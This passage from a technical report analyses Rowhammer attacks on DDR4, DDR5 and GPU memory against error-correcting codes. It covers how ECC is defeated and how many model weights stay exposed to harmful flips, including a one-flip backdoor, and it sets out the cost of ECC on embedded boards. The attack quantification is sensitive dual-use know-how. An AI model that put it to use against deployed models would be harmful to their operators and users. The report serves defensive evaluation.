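The tests on server modules fit this account. The team hammered 1,024 rows on each of the ten modules for one to five refresh periods, nominally 32 milliseconds each, and counted the rows with at least one visible flip. Three of the modules show the range of results.

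| Module | 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods | 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB, April 2023 | 22.5% | 92.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 GB, July 2023 | 4.9% | 53.6% | 77.1% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| 16 GB, February 2024 | 18.5% | 80.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Jattke gives two reasons for the rise. First, flips build up in a codeword. Second, a row is easiest to flip when hammering starts right after its own refresh, and a longer attack makes it more likely that every row is hammered for a full refresh period at some point.

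The experiment does not separate build-up from timing, and timing could account for much of the effect. The April 2023 module needed 11,054 refresh commands to refresh every row, instead of the usual 8,192. At one command every 3.9 microseconds, that takes about 43 milliseconds. An attack that starts at a random moment may have to last twice as long, or 2.7 nominal periods, before every row has gone through one full period. By then, nearly all rows on this module had already flipped. The July 2023 module is better evidence for a build-up, because its share of flipped rows was still growing between the fourth and fifth periods. But the thesis gives no actual refresh period for that module, so this evidence is only suggestive.

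So the mechanism is certain, because it follows from how the chip handles reads, but its share in the Phoenix results is not known.

### What TRR contributed and what the code contributed

No one in these studies could switch off on-die ECC, so the studies have no direct measurement of the protection it adds. The tests did vary TRR, which allows a comparison.

| Test | Memory | TRR | On-die ECC | Result |
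|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting RowHammer* | DDR4 | Off | None | First flip at 10,000 to 17,500 |
| *Revisiting RowHammer* | LPDDR4 | Off | On | First flip at 4,800 to 16,800 |
| *REFault* | DDR5, Samsung and Micron | Off | On | First flip at about 16,000 |
| *ZenHammer* | DDR5, ten modules | On | On | Flips on 1 of 10 |
| *ZenHammer*, repeated | DDR5, SK Hynix | On | On | Flips on 0 of 15 |
| Phoenix | The same 15 modules | Evaded | On | Flips on 15 of 15 |

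The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they cover the same modules with the same on-die ECC. Only the method of dealing with TRR changed, and the number of modules with bit flips went from none to all. The *REFault* result is consistent with this for two other manufacturers. With TRR out of action, DDR5 with on-die ECC flips at about the same hammer count as DDR4 without ECC.

On-die ECC did not keep any of the modules safe once the attack had bypassed TRR. It surely reduces the number of flips that reach the processor, perhaps by a large factor, which could matter on a module with few weak cells. It may also be why the attacker needs a longer search or more hammering before the first flip appears.

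Faster refresh gave less protection than the standard suggests. DDR5 is supposed to refresh every row twice as often as DDR4, which would halve the time available for hammering. On the two SK Hynix modules the team measured, the refresh periods were about 43 and 65 milliseconds, compared with 64 milliseconds for DDR4.

### Responses from manufacturers

Phoenix is listed as CVE-2025-6202 in the public catalogue of security flaws. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre supplied the entry in the GCVE (2025) database, which names Hynix DDR5 devices. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) gives the severity as 7.1 out of 10 and quotes the ETH group as saying it had proved that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer".

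According to SecurityWeek, the researchers informed SK Hynix and other companies before publication. They also suggested tripling the refresh rate as a stopgap, with an overhead of 8.4%. 3DTested's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that AMD responded with a firmware update for desktop machines. The researchers had not been able to confirm that the update works.

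Google, whose staff took part in the research, writes in its post that existing defences make attacks harder "but not impossible", and describes both TRR and ECC as probabilistic measures that an informed attacker can get round. On-die ECC always corrects a single flip in a codeword. It is probabilistic only in that chance determines whether a module has two weak cells in the same codeword, which an attacker can find out by testing. Google adds that current ECC schemes were never meant as a security measure and cannot reliably detect this kind of error. It considers PRAC, which counts the activations of every row, the reliable remedy, but DDR5 systems on the market at the time did not support it.

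Cojocar and Leong (2026) take a milder view in *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?*, a post on Intel's security blog. They write that bit flips on DDR5 are to be expected despite on-die ECC, since any code has a limit. They treat ECC as one layer of defence among several and do not regard the flips as a failure of the code. Their main complaint is that outsiders can hardly check a defence that lies entirely inside the memory chip. That seems fair, given that the Phoenix team spent about two person-years on its work, half of it getting the test board to run reliably.

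Cojocar and Leong also say that Intel has worked to reproduce the Phoenix results, but they don't report the outcome. They admit that Rowhammer resistance has not traditionally been a standard part of the tests that memory must pass for Intel platforms. Intel now works with independent laboratories that assess memory modules for Rowhammer resistance. Such an assessment would be more informative to a buyer than the presence of on-die ECC, which every DDR5 module has.

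### How far the results reach

All the modules in the Phoenix tests came from SK Hynix. The thesis attributes this choice to the company's market share, the largest of any DRAM maker, and to the slow manual work of analysing each TRR design. Jattke expects that Samsung and Micron modules would take about as long to analyse, and he does not know whether the same approach would work on them. The *REFault* modules with Samsung and Micron chips flipped readily without refresh, so their cells are vulnerable, but their TRR may have fewer gaps, or different ones. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers warned against assuming that other makers' modules are safe.

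The desktop attack ran only on AMD's Zen 4 processors. Intel's Raptor Lake processors have an additional Rowhammer defence in the memory controller, and Jattke knew of no attack that gets past both this defence and the memory chip's own TRR.

The tests support the claim that on-die ECC does not help against Phoenix, but not the further claim, in Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, that ECC does not help either. Flips appeared on all ten server modules, but the test board does not apply a server's own error-correcting code to the data. Jattke lists the effect of system-level ECC on Phoenix as an open question, to be studied first in theory and then on a real server.

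The team also attacked page tables, not neural networks, but the same flips would corrupt weights too. In a float16 model, the dangerous flip changes the top exponent bit from 0 to 1. On the least vulnerable desktop module, 19 of the 43 visible flips went from 0 to 1. On the most vulnerable, 18,446 of the 30,969 did. If the test data were half zeros and the flips fell evenly on all bit positions, the same rates across a whole 16 GB model would expose about 140 to 137,000 weights to this flip.

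These numbers give only a rough sense of scale, because the attacker still has to get the model's data into the right rows. But even 140 candidates may be enough for an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. Public weights also help the attacker, who then knows in advance what data the codewords will hold and can search for flips using that data.

An attack on int8 weights would be much harder, because it typically needs ten or more well-placed flips. On the least vulnerable module, with perhaps 14 to 21 failed codewords in 256 MB, a suitable set of flips might not exist. A hidden backdoor may need only one flip, but the extra wrong bits from the failed codeword could reveal the backdoor.

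## Attacks on ECC in servers and GPUs

Most large models run on machines with system-level ECC, where the memory controller itself checks the data. Researchers have bypassed this ECC on servers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory and on one Nvidia workstation GPU. Nobody appears to have done so on a DDR5 server. Every successful attack flipped several bits in one codeword, and none of the attacks targeted model weights.

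### The first break, on DDR3

In 2019, Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues presented ECCploit in *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, a Rowhammer attack that evaded ECC on machines with DDR3 memory. For some years after 2014, many security researchers had assumed that Rowhammer could at worst crash a machine with ECC memory, because an attacker might cause uncorrectable errors but seemed very unlikely to flip exactly the bits needed to evade the decoder.

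Processor makers keep their codes secret, so the team first had to recover them. The data sheet for an AMD Opteron listed the syndromes. For one Intel Xeon, the team used Rowhammer to flip single bits and read the syndrome of each, then checked the result by shorting a data line to ground with a pair of syringe needles. The syndrome of several flips is the sum of their individual syndromes, so one measurement per bit position is enough to predict the decoder's response to any pattern. Two other Xeons did not report ECC errors, so the team chilled the memory modules from those machines to preserve the contents, moved them to the Opteron and worked out the stored check bits there. The codes recovered for those two Xeons contain a few mistakes.

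They then counted how many rows of real memory had enough flips in the right places to corrupt data without stopping the machine.

| Machine | Flips needed | Rows with such flips, vulnerable ECC module | Rows with such flips, average of 14 desktop modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron | 3, one of them in the check bits | 0.12% | 7.42% |
| AMD Opteron | 4 within 16 bytes of data | 0.12% | 2.84% |
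| Intel Xeon, alarms working | 4 within 8 bytes of data | 0.06% | 0.65% |
| Intel Xeon, default software | 2 within 8 bytes of data | 0.60% | 10.89% |

The Opteron's chipkill-type code can correct any errors within one eight-bit symbol, but three flips could defeat it, while the Xeon's code required four. How well a code handles a failed chip is a poor guide to how well it handles a few scattered flips.

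The Xeon in the last row of the table failed in a different way. Its decoder detected double flips, but the standard Linux driver failed to set up error reporting, so the machine kept running with the wrong data. SECDED protects a model from double flips only if the system responds when one is detected.

The percentages are small, but an attacker has many rows to search. The team hammered about 109,000 rows on the ECC module, and 0.06% of those is about 65 rows. Modules differed greatly. Of the ECC modules the team ordered from four manufacturers, only those from one manufacturer had flips that could corrupt data on both machines. Among the 14 desktop modules, whose flips came from a public database, the worst had suitable flips for the first pattern in 51% of its rows, while four had no undetectable pattern.

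ECC also hides single flips from the attacker, which makes weak cells harder to find, but corrections slow down reads. On the Xeon, a read that needed correction took over 500 times as long as a normal read. On the Opteron, it took only about 1% longer, which was still measurable. An attacker can therefore use read times to find weak cells one at a time, without crashing the machine, because the ECC corrects each flip.

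Cojocar and colleagues conclude that ECC makes reliable attacks harder but not impossible. Their results support both parts of that.

### Intel servers with DDR4

DDR4 introduced target row refresh (TRR), and for several years nobody published an attack that defeated both TRR and ECC on a server. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang et al., 2025) demonstrated one on Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake servers with default settings.

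All 30 Hynix server modules tested, dating from 2017 to 2022, had bit flips on a test board that controls the memory directly. On a real server with ECC switched off, 24 did. The six modules without flips on the server had the weakest cells, with a first flip at 18,000 to 19,000 activations on average, against 28,000 to 66,000 for the others. Their TRR was harder to bypass, and as in the Phoenix tests on DDR5, the quality of the TRR mattered more than the resistance of the cells to flipping.

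Most of the 24 vulnerable modules had around 100 flips in each 8 KB row, which holds 1,024 words of 64 bits. If those flips were scattered at random, about five words in every row would contain two flips, so an attacker would have many double errors to use.

The team then recorded the traffic on the memory bus with a logic analyser and worked out Intel's code. The code can correct errors across a whole chip. It has a distance of four, so four flips can turn one valid codeword into another. More surprisingly, two flips can often trigger a wrong correction.

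A SECDED decoder with the same distance would detect every double flip. Intel's decoder probably behaves differently because it has to repair whole chips, so it accepts a correction that changes several bits as long as they all come from one chip. Suppose two valid codewords, A and B, differ in four bits, with two in one chip and one in each of two other chips. The memory holds A, and the attacker flips the two bits that are in separate chips. The resulting string is two flips from both A and B. The decoder can reach B by changing bits in one chip, but returning to A would require changing bits in two. It therefore changes two more bits to produce B and records a successful correction.

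| Decoder for a code of distance four | One flip | Several flips in one chip | Two flips in different chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED | Corrects it | Detects two; no guarantee for more | Always detects them |
| Built to repair a chip | Corrects it | Can correct them | May deliver four wrong bits |

Intel's choice is sensible for random faults, because chips fail and two independent flips in one codeword are rare. But an attacker may need only two flips to defeat the ECC.

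Intel's memory controller also scrambles the data by combining it with a string of pseudorandom bits. This is mainly meant to keep the electrical load on the bus even, but it could also hinder an attacker, because whether a cell flips depends on the value it holds. Kamadan and colleagues found that the string was the same after every restart and on different machines, so an attacker who has worked it out once can account for it.

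With ECC and scrambling on, the team took about two and a half hours to produce visible bit flips without a crash. They used the flips to alter a cryptographic key in memory, so the server accepted messages the key's owner had not signed. When they reported the results in January 2025, Intel considered the problem out of scope.

RAMBleed, an earlier attack described in the same paper, used Rowhammer to read other programs' data on DDR3 servers, even when ECC corrected the flips. ECC therefore does not keep a model's weights secret, even when it prevents their corruption.

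### Why ECC stopped the first GPU attacks

Rowhammer attacks reached GPUs only in 2025, when GPUHammer ruined the accuracy of image classifiers with single bit flips. Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, followed in 2026. All four worked on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, but only with ECC off.

In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues compare how many bits each attack flipped. Their own attack, which they will present at the ACM CCS conference in November 2026, flips far more. A simple estimate shows why the difference matters. One gigabyte holds about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. If *F* flips fall on them at random, the expected number of blocks with two flips is

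F² / (2 × 67 million)

| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB, ECC off | Expected double flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 | 39 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | 42 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | 98 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | 1,060 |

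At GDDRHammer's rate, all 48 GB of an A6000 would contain only about 0.2 double flips, so a single-error-correcting code would very probably have repaired every flip these early attacks could cause on the card. The number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so 150 times as many flips produce about 23,000 times as many double flips.

Nvidia first advised customers to make sure ECC was on for workstation and data-centre products from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list post relaying a report from The Register, dates the advisory to 9 July 2025. The advice fitted the evidence at the time, since Nvidia noted in the advisory that the A6000 in the GPUHammer test had been running without system-level ECC.

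Turning on ECC takes up 6.25% of a GDDR6 card's memory and slows the card by up to 10%. Several cloud services leave ECC off by default, and Lin and colleagues rented three of their four cards from a provider that did not let them turn it on.

### GPUThor with ECC off

GPUThor hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank. Earlier attacks spent most of their activations on decoy rows to distract TRR. GPUThor activates the rows next to the target about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did and still gets past TRR. When the team ran GPUHammer's method on the same four cards, it found 22 flips on the A6000, compared with GPUThor's 57,247.

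The resulting flip rates are close to those of attacks on ordinary computer memory, where the highest published rate for DDR4 is about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. The weakest cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. This threshold was a poor predictor of a card's overall vulnerability, since the A5000 had the highest threshold and by far the most flips.

The team counted how many 16-byte blocks held more than one flip. The next table compares these counts with those expected if the same number of flips were placed at random.

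| GPU | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected at random | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |

Random placement would produce about 335 double flips across the four cards, and the team found 387. These numbers are surprisingly close, since researchers often describe Rowhammer flips as clustered. The comparison is rough because some cells flip only when certain data surround them, but it suggests that the total number of flips on these cards explains most of the double flips and that clustering adds only a little. The same calculation predicts about 0.5 triple flips on the A5000. The team found two, which is more than expected but too few to support a conclusion.

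A defence that reduces the number of flips would therefore make ECC much more effective. Halving the flips would leave about a quarter of the double errors and an eighth of the triple errors.

### GPUThor with ECC on

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues could test only the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. Across four banks, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. Each bank took about a day, so an uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour. For the more vulnerable A5000, they estimate one every 20 minutes.

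The resulting crashes could keep a cloud GPU out of service about 23% of the time. In demonstrations on this card, a program without special rights also gained full control of the host computer.

The errors also gave evidence about the structure of Nvidia's error-correcting code, which the company does not publish. The card stores two check bytes for every 32-byte block of data. It sometimes corrected two flips in the same block, and whenever it reported an uncorrectable error, at least two flips were in the same block. The team concludes that each 16-byte half has its own SECDED code with one check byte.

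This can't be quite right, because a SECDED code for 16 bytes needs nine check bits and a byte has only eight. With eight, the decoder would silently miscorrect about half of all double flips, as the code inside DDR5 chips does, but the only silent corruption in the test came from a triple flip. The two check bytes probably form one code for the whole 32 bytes. Sixteen check bits give 65,536 possible syndromes, and only 18,769 are needed to cover every case with at most one flip in each half, which leaves plenty for reporting two flips in the same half.

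The silent corruption happened much as coding theory predicts. After three bits flipped in one block, the card's ECC changed a fourth bit and recorded a corrected error.

The card detected 94 uncorrectable errors but did not fully contain them. Its decoder often changed further bits, leaving 2 to 13 wrong bits, with an average of about five. Running programs could then read the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. A language model could use a wrong weight in that time, but it would crash almost at once, so the greater danger is to data that controls access to memory.

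After each uncorrectable error, the card is designed to replace the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, so the ninth error in a bank makes the card report itself as defective and qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's warranty rules. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours.

### What the GPU results mean for weights

The ECC-on test roughly indicates how many weights remain exposed. The four banks hold half a gigabyte, so one silent corruption in them would correspond to about 32 in a 16 GB model. Each corruption leaves about four wrong bits in a block. In float16 weights, perhaps one such block in six or seven would have a top exponent bit changed from 0 to 1, the flip that can ruin a model, so there would be about five candidates.

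Without ECC, the same card would have about 1.8 million flips in 16 GB. If half of all flips go from 0 to 1, about 57,000 of them would change a top exponent bit in the harmful direction. By this estimate, ECC leaves the attacker with about one in ten thousand of those options. The figure for ECC rests on a single event and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Finding the few that remain would also be slow and conspicuous. At the rate in the test, an attacker who hammered blindly would crash the card dozens of times for each silent corruption. Lin and colleagues describe a more careful search that avoids the crashes, but it took about four days. The attacker would still have to get the right part of the model into the right row.

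Wrecking an int8 model would be even harder, because it would take several bad codewords instead of one. So ECC, if the operator has switched it on, makes a targeted attack on weights in a GPU unlikely but not impossible.

### Nvidia's advice since August 2026

The team told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the company's new security notice to 21 August, a few days before the paper came out. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing resources among researchers, passed the advice on to its members. Nvidia now recommends several measures together:

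- system-level ECC on every GPU that supports it;
- an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access;
- data-centre products where security matters most;
- monitoring of memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows;
- a review of who shares a GPU with whom.

OSG writes that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that a new driver alone does not solve the problem. This is a change from 2025, when ECC was the main recommendation.

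The items on this list are not equally useful for protecting model weights. The IOMMU protects the host's main memory from a compromised GPU, but it does not protect weights already in the GPU's own memory. It does not fully protect the host either. Lin and colleagues report that the takeover based on their one silent corruption worked with the IOMMU on.

Keeping untrusted users off the GPU is more effective, because an attacker must be able to run programs on it. Monitoring can also help, because the search for weak cells produces many corrected errors. But the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops counting, so operators should treat a sudden rise as a warning rather than wait for a large total.

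### Which GPUs the results cover

GPUThor caused flips on all four Ampere workstation cards listed above. It caused none on several others, including the A10 and the mobile RTX 3080, which are also Ampere cards, and newer Ada cards such as the L4 and L40. The RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, and the A30, which uses HBM2, had none either. The team hammered rows from one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards.

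The A10 resisted the attack even though it uses the same GPU chip and the same type of memory as three of the vulnerable cards, so the age of the design can't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that its memory may have a different TRR, or may simply not be vulnerable.

One attack's failure to flip bits is weak evidence that memory is safe. Fifteen DDR5 modules withstood one method, but Phoenix flipped bits in all of them. On the A6000, the published rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year, with no change to the hardware.

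Even so, the distinction matters for large models, because most of them run on data-centre GPUs with HBM. The A30 is the only HBM card in the test. The paper argues that a triple flip would still get past the ECC of an A100, which is also SECDED, but the team has not shown any flips on one. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so other users of the card need not lose their work. HBM3 and GDDR7 add on-die ECC, but according to the paper they will probably remain vulnerable to multiple flips. This is reasonable given the DDR5 results, but nobody has tested it on a GPU.

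Some press reports overstate the paper's results. The Next Web writes that GPUThor took over the host with ECC on for all four workstation cards, and that the 387 double flips occurred with ECC on. In the paper, ECC was on only for the A6000, and the 387 double flips come from tests with ECC off.

### DDR5 servers with two layers of ECC

A DDR5 server usually has on-die ECC in each memory chip and a second error-correcting code in the memory controller. No published attack on DDR5 has caused flips that get past both. The Phoenix attack caused flips on ten DDR5 server modules, but on a test board without ECC in the memory controller.

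The desktop results allow a rough estimate of how many errors such a code would have to handle. On the 15 desktop modules, about three in every 10,000 on-die codewords failed on average, meaning the chip delivered wrong data. The estimate assumes a server module with ten chips, eight for data and two for check bits, and independent failures in different chips. On this module, a 16 GB model fills 125 million groups of ten on-die codewords, one from each chip.

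| What the controller can repair | What it takes to exceed the limit | Expected number in a 16 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One failed codeword | 300,000 |
| Any damage from one chip | Failures in two chips of the same group | About 500 |
| Any eight wrong bytes in a 64-byte access | At least three chips, with three wrong bits each in the same access | Far below 1 |

The second row describes a code that can repair one failed chip and little else. Those 500 groups would crash the server if the code also detects damage from two chips, but some could silently deliver wrong weights if it behaves like Intel's DDR4 code. The Reed-Solomon code with 16 check bytes, shown in the third row, does much better. A failed on-die codeword usually delivers only two or three wrong bits, so two such failures leave at most six wrong bytes.

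These are averages for SK Hynix desktop modules, and the worst module had more than twice the average number of visible flips. Doubling the failure rate would quadruple the second figure. An attacker can also search for the weakest rows and choose the surrounding data, so the real margin is smaller than the table's figures imply. The ranking of the codes should still hold, but a buyer usually can't find out which code a server uses.

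*RAMPART* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues at Rambus, 2023) proposes a way to make chipkill more reliable against Rowhammer. It models a server in which each memory chip arranges its rows in a different order. In an ordinary module, the same two rows are neighbours in every chip, so hammering one can flip bits in the other across all the chips at once. With different arrangements, the victim rows have a different address in each chip, so all the flips at any one address come from a single chip and chipkill can repair them.

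The design also relies on scrubbing, which removes the flips before another attack can add more. To cause an uncorrectable error, an attacker would have to succeed twice, in different chips, before the scrub reaches the damaged data. This is an improvement, but the scrub has to be quick. If a full pass takes a day, as recommended for DDR5's built-in scrub, an attacker has plenty of time for a second attempt, since the Phoenix attack on a desktop took about five minutes.

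## What check bits cost on small embedded models

A server can spare an eighth of its memory for check bits. But a microcontroller that recognizes spoken commands or classifies small images often has only a few hundred kilobytes of SRAM, so check bits take up space the model could use.

### Block size and memory

The number of check bits grows much more slowly than the block they protect, so the relative memory overhead of SECDED depends mainly on the block size. The table shows this overhead for a model with 250,000 int8 weights, which take up 250 kB. The last column is for a microcontroller with 320 kB of SRAM that holds both the weights and the check bits.

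| Data bits per block | Check bits | Overhead | Extra memory for the model | SRAM left of 320 kB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 156 kB | Does not fit |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 94 kB | Does not fit |
| 32 | 7 | 21.9% | 55 kB | 15 kB |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 31 kB | 39 kB |
| 128 | 9 | 7.0% | 18 kB | 52 kB |

Without ECC, the model leaves 70 kB for activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. With ECC on 64-bit blocks, the check bits take up nearly half of that space. The problem is smaller on devices that keep the weights in flash and use SRAM only for activations, because flash is usually more plentiful.

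Wider blocks need fewer check bits in total but give less protection, since the code still corrects only one flip per block. Suppose each bit independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Without ECC, about 200 of the model's two million weight bits would be wrong. The next table shows the errors that remain after SECDED correction.

| Data bits per block | Expected blocks with two or more flips | Weights per block | Weights in those blocks |
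|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 1.46 | 16 | 23 |

Going from 8-bit to 128-bit blocks cuts the memory overhead of the check bits by a factor of nine but raises the expected number of failed blocks by a factor of seven. Each failure also affects sixteen weights instead of one. At one wrong bit in a million, all the failure counts are 10,000 times smaller, so the block size with the least overhead is the obvious choice.

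A device can also discard a damaged block and lose little if the block is narrow. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) gave each 16-bit weight of LeNet, a small digit classifier, its own SECDED code. When the decoder detected two flips in a weight, the circuit set that weight to zero. LeNet's 80,680 weights take up about 161 kB, close to the size of the example above.

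| Bit error rate | No ECC | SECDED only | SECDED and zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 10^−3 | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| 10^−2 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

These are median accuracies in simulation, and the intact network scores 98.9%. At an error rate of 10^−3, about 19 weights should contain two or more flips. Leaving those weights wrong reduced accuracy by a third, while setting them to zero caused no measurable loss. At 10^−2, about a hundred weights should contain three or more flips, which SECDED can mistake for a single flip. When Raji and colleagues allowed at most two flips per weight at this rate, accuracy stayed at 98.7%, so the triple flips caused the failure. Their headline claim, an improvement of over 300% at an error rate of 10%, also comes from the runs with this restriction.

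Zeroing works because most trained weights are close to zero. With 128-bit blocks, the same rule would zero sixteen int8 weights at a time.

### Weights are easier to protect than activations

Check bits depend on every bit in the block, so to write less than a full block, the memory controller must read the whole block, correct any errors, and write it back with the new data and new check bits. A DDR5 chip does the same internally.

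*Deploying DDR Inline ECC on TDA4VE* (Meng, Bai and Song), a guide to a Texas Instruments processor for cars and robots, recommends keeping this read-modify-write step switched on. Without it, partial writes leave check bits that do not match the data, and the system reports intermittent faults.

Weights add very little of this overhead because the device writes them once, in full blocks, and then only reads them. Activations change with every input. An int8 layer produces one byte per output, and if the program stores each byte as it appears, filling a 64-bit block takes eight reads and eight writes instead of a single write. Collecting eight outputs in registers and storing them together avoids the extra accesses, provided the processor can write 64 bits at once. Many microcontrollers write at most 32 bits at a time, which is a good reason to use 32-bit blocks for activations even though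 they need more check bits per data bit.

Activations also need less protection, because a flipped activation affects only one inference, while a flipped weight persists across inferences. When memory is short, it therefore makes sense to protect the weights first.

### Circuits, delay and energy

Many microcontrollers for cars and industrial safety systems already have SECDED on their SRAM and flash. The check bits take up extra chip area, but the advertised capacity normally counts only data, so a 250 kB model takes up 250 kB of it. Programming flash can change bits in only one direction until the next erase, so software usually cannot update part of a protected block in place. This hardly matters for weights, which change only when a new model ships.

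On a microcontroller without built-in ECC, software can check the weights. If checking a 64-bit block takes 50 processor cycles, one pass over the 250 kB model takes about 1.6 million cycles, or 16 milliseconds at 100 MHz. That would be a long delay to add to every inference, but an hourly pass would use very little processor time. Since random flips are rare, an occasional pass is usually enough.

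Hardware decoders take up little area compared with the memory they serve, and far less than the cells that store the check bits. In an AMD study, *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) designed ECC circuits for the on-chip SRAM of AI accelerators. Their standard SECDED circuit occupies about 0.025 square millimetres in an old 130-nanometre process. If it shrinks as they estimate for a related circuit, it would take up roughly 0.6% of the area of a 64 KB SRAM block at 7 nanometres.

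Stronger codes need much more circuit area and take longer to decode. In the same study, a BCH code that corrects two flips needs about four times the circuit area of SECDED. *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) cites DRAM codes that take from several to tens of clock cycles to decode, depending on how many errors they correct.

The decoder's location affects hardware overhead as much as the choice of code does. Raji and colleagues attached an ECC unit to every neuron of their accelerator and report an overhead of 47%, or 47.5% with the circuit that sets weights to zero. They put the overhead of triplicating the hardware and taking a majority vote at 200%. A single decoder at the memory port would serve many neurons in turn, so it should add far less hardware than one per neuron.

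All the area figures come from circuit design tools and models. Mubarik and colleagues have not built a chip, and they leave tests on a physical layout to future work.

### Inline ECC on edge boards

Larger edge devices, such as vehicle computers and robot controllers, use DRAM. A server module has extra chips for the check bits, but a small board often has no room for them and no spare data lines. Inline ECC instead stores the check bits in ordinary memory, which leaves less memory for programs.

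NXP's *ECC on i.MX 8 Series* (2022) describes two ways to store check bits. Two processors in the family have a 40-bit memory connection, with 32 lines for data and 8 for check bits, which are stored in a separate chip. Others have 16 or 32 lines and use inline ECC, which reserves an eighth of the memory for check bits. Both methods use a SECDED code with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits.

A board can reserve more memory for check bits than the code requires. Nvidia's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform* describes an earlier version of its vehicle software in which the code needs 10 check bits for every 256 data bits, or 3.9%. But the layout reserves one 512-byte region for every seven regions of data, and the check bits for those seven regions fill only 140 of the 512 bytes. Nvidia presumably accepts the waste because regular regions make addresses easier to compute.

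| Platform | Check bits stored | Code overhead | Share of DRAM reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus | 8 per 64 | 12.5% | 1/8 |
| Nvidia DRIVE OS 5.1 | 10 per 256 | 3.9% | 1/8 |
| Nvidia IGX Thor, inline mode | 16 per 256 | 6.25% | 1/16 |
| Nvidia IGX Thor, Alt-Link mode | 16 per 256 | 6.25% | None |

The last two rows come from Nvidia's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, which covers a newer board for industrial and medical machines. The board's Alt-Link mode puts the check bits in a dedicated area inside the memory chip and sends them over a separate path. This keeps the usual capacity available, but it works only with certain Micron chips.

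Inline ECC also affects speed, though the manufacturers disagree about how much. NXP's *i.MX 8M Plus Inline ECC function* warns of slower memory access, because data and check bits share the same 32 lines. Nvidia's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*, for a recent version of the vehicle software, states that ECC needs no extra bandwidth. But Nvidia's Thor guide says Alt-Link has better bandwidth than inline mode, so inline ECC must reduce bandwidth at least on that board. None of these documents gives a measured slowdown.

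The access pattern probably explains much of the difference in practice. With 8 check bits per 64 data bits, 64 bytes of check data cover 512 bytes of weights. A controller that reads the weights in order and caches the check data adds about one eighth to the memory traffic. Small, scattered reads could each need a second memory access. Inference reads most weights in long sequential runs, which favours the lower overhead.

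On some processors, the developer can choose which regions to protect. Meng and colleagues name neural-network parameters as an example of data worth protecting when full coverage has too much overhead. Texas Instruments' *Enabling TI’s inline ECC for DDR* similarly recommends protecting code, data and constants but not image buffers of several megabytes. If the reserved space shrinks with the protected region, a 40 MB model needs 5 MB of check bits, regardless of total memory size. For systems that need a safety certificate, Meng and colleagues generally recommend protecting everything.

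Inline ECC also lengthens start-up. DRAM holds random contents at power-on, so the check bits don't match the data, and checking them immediately would report many false errors. The system must first write to every protected location. Meng and colleagues measured about 147 milliseconds for 4 GB, using a dedicated data-transfer unit instead of the processor. At that speed, a 40 MB region would take about 1.5 milliseconds.

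Boards respond differently to uncorrectable errors. IGX Thor resets when it detects a double-bit error and excludes the faulty page on the next start. A vehicle or robot must be able to tolerate that interruption while it is moving.

Buyers should also check whether their board supports ECC and whether it is on. A reply in the forum thread *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano* says that the AGX Orin Industrial is the only Nvidia Orin module that supports it, even though the cheaper Nano's processor cores have their own ECC. In another thread, *How do I check or test Memory ECC feature on AGX Orin*, a user reports that the industrial module shows 56 GB of usable memory, seven eighths of 64 GB. Nvidia's vehicle software turns ECC on by default in its safety version and leaves it off in the ordinary one.

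### Protecting only the bits that matter

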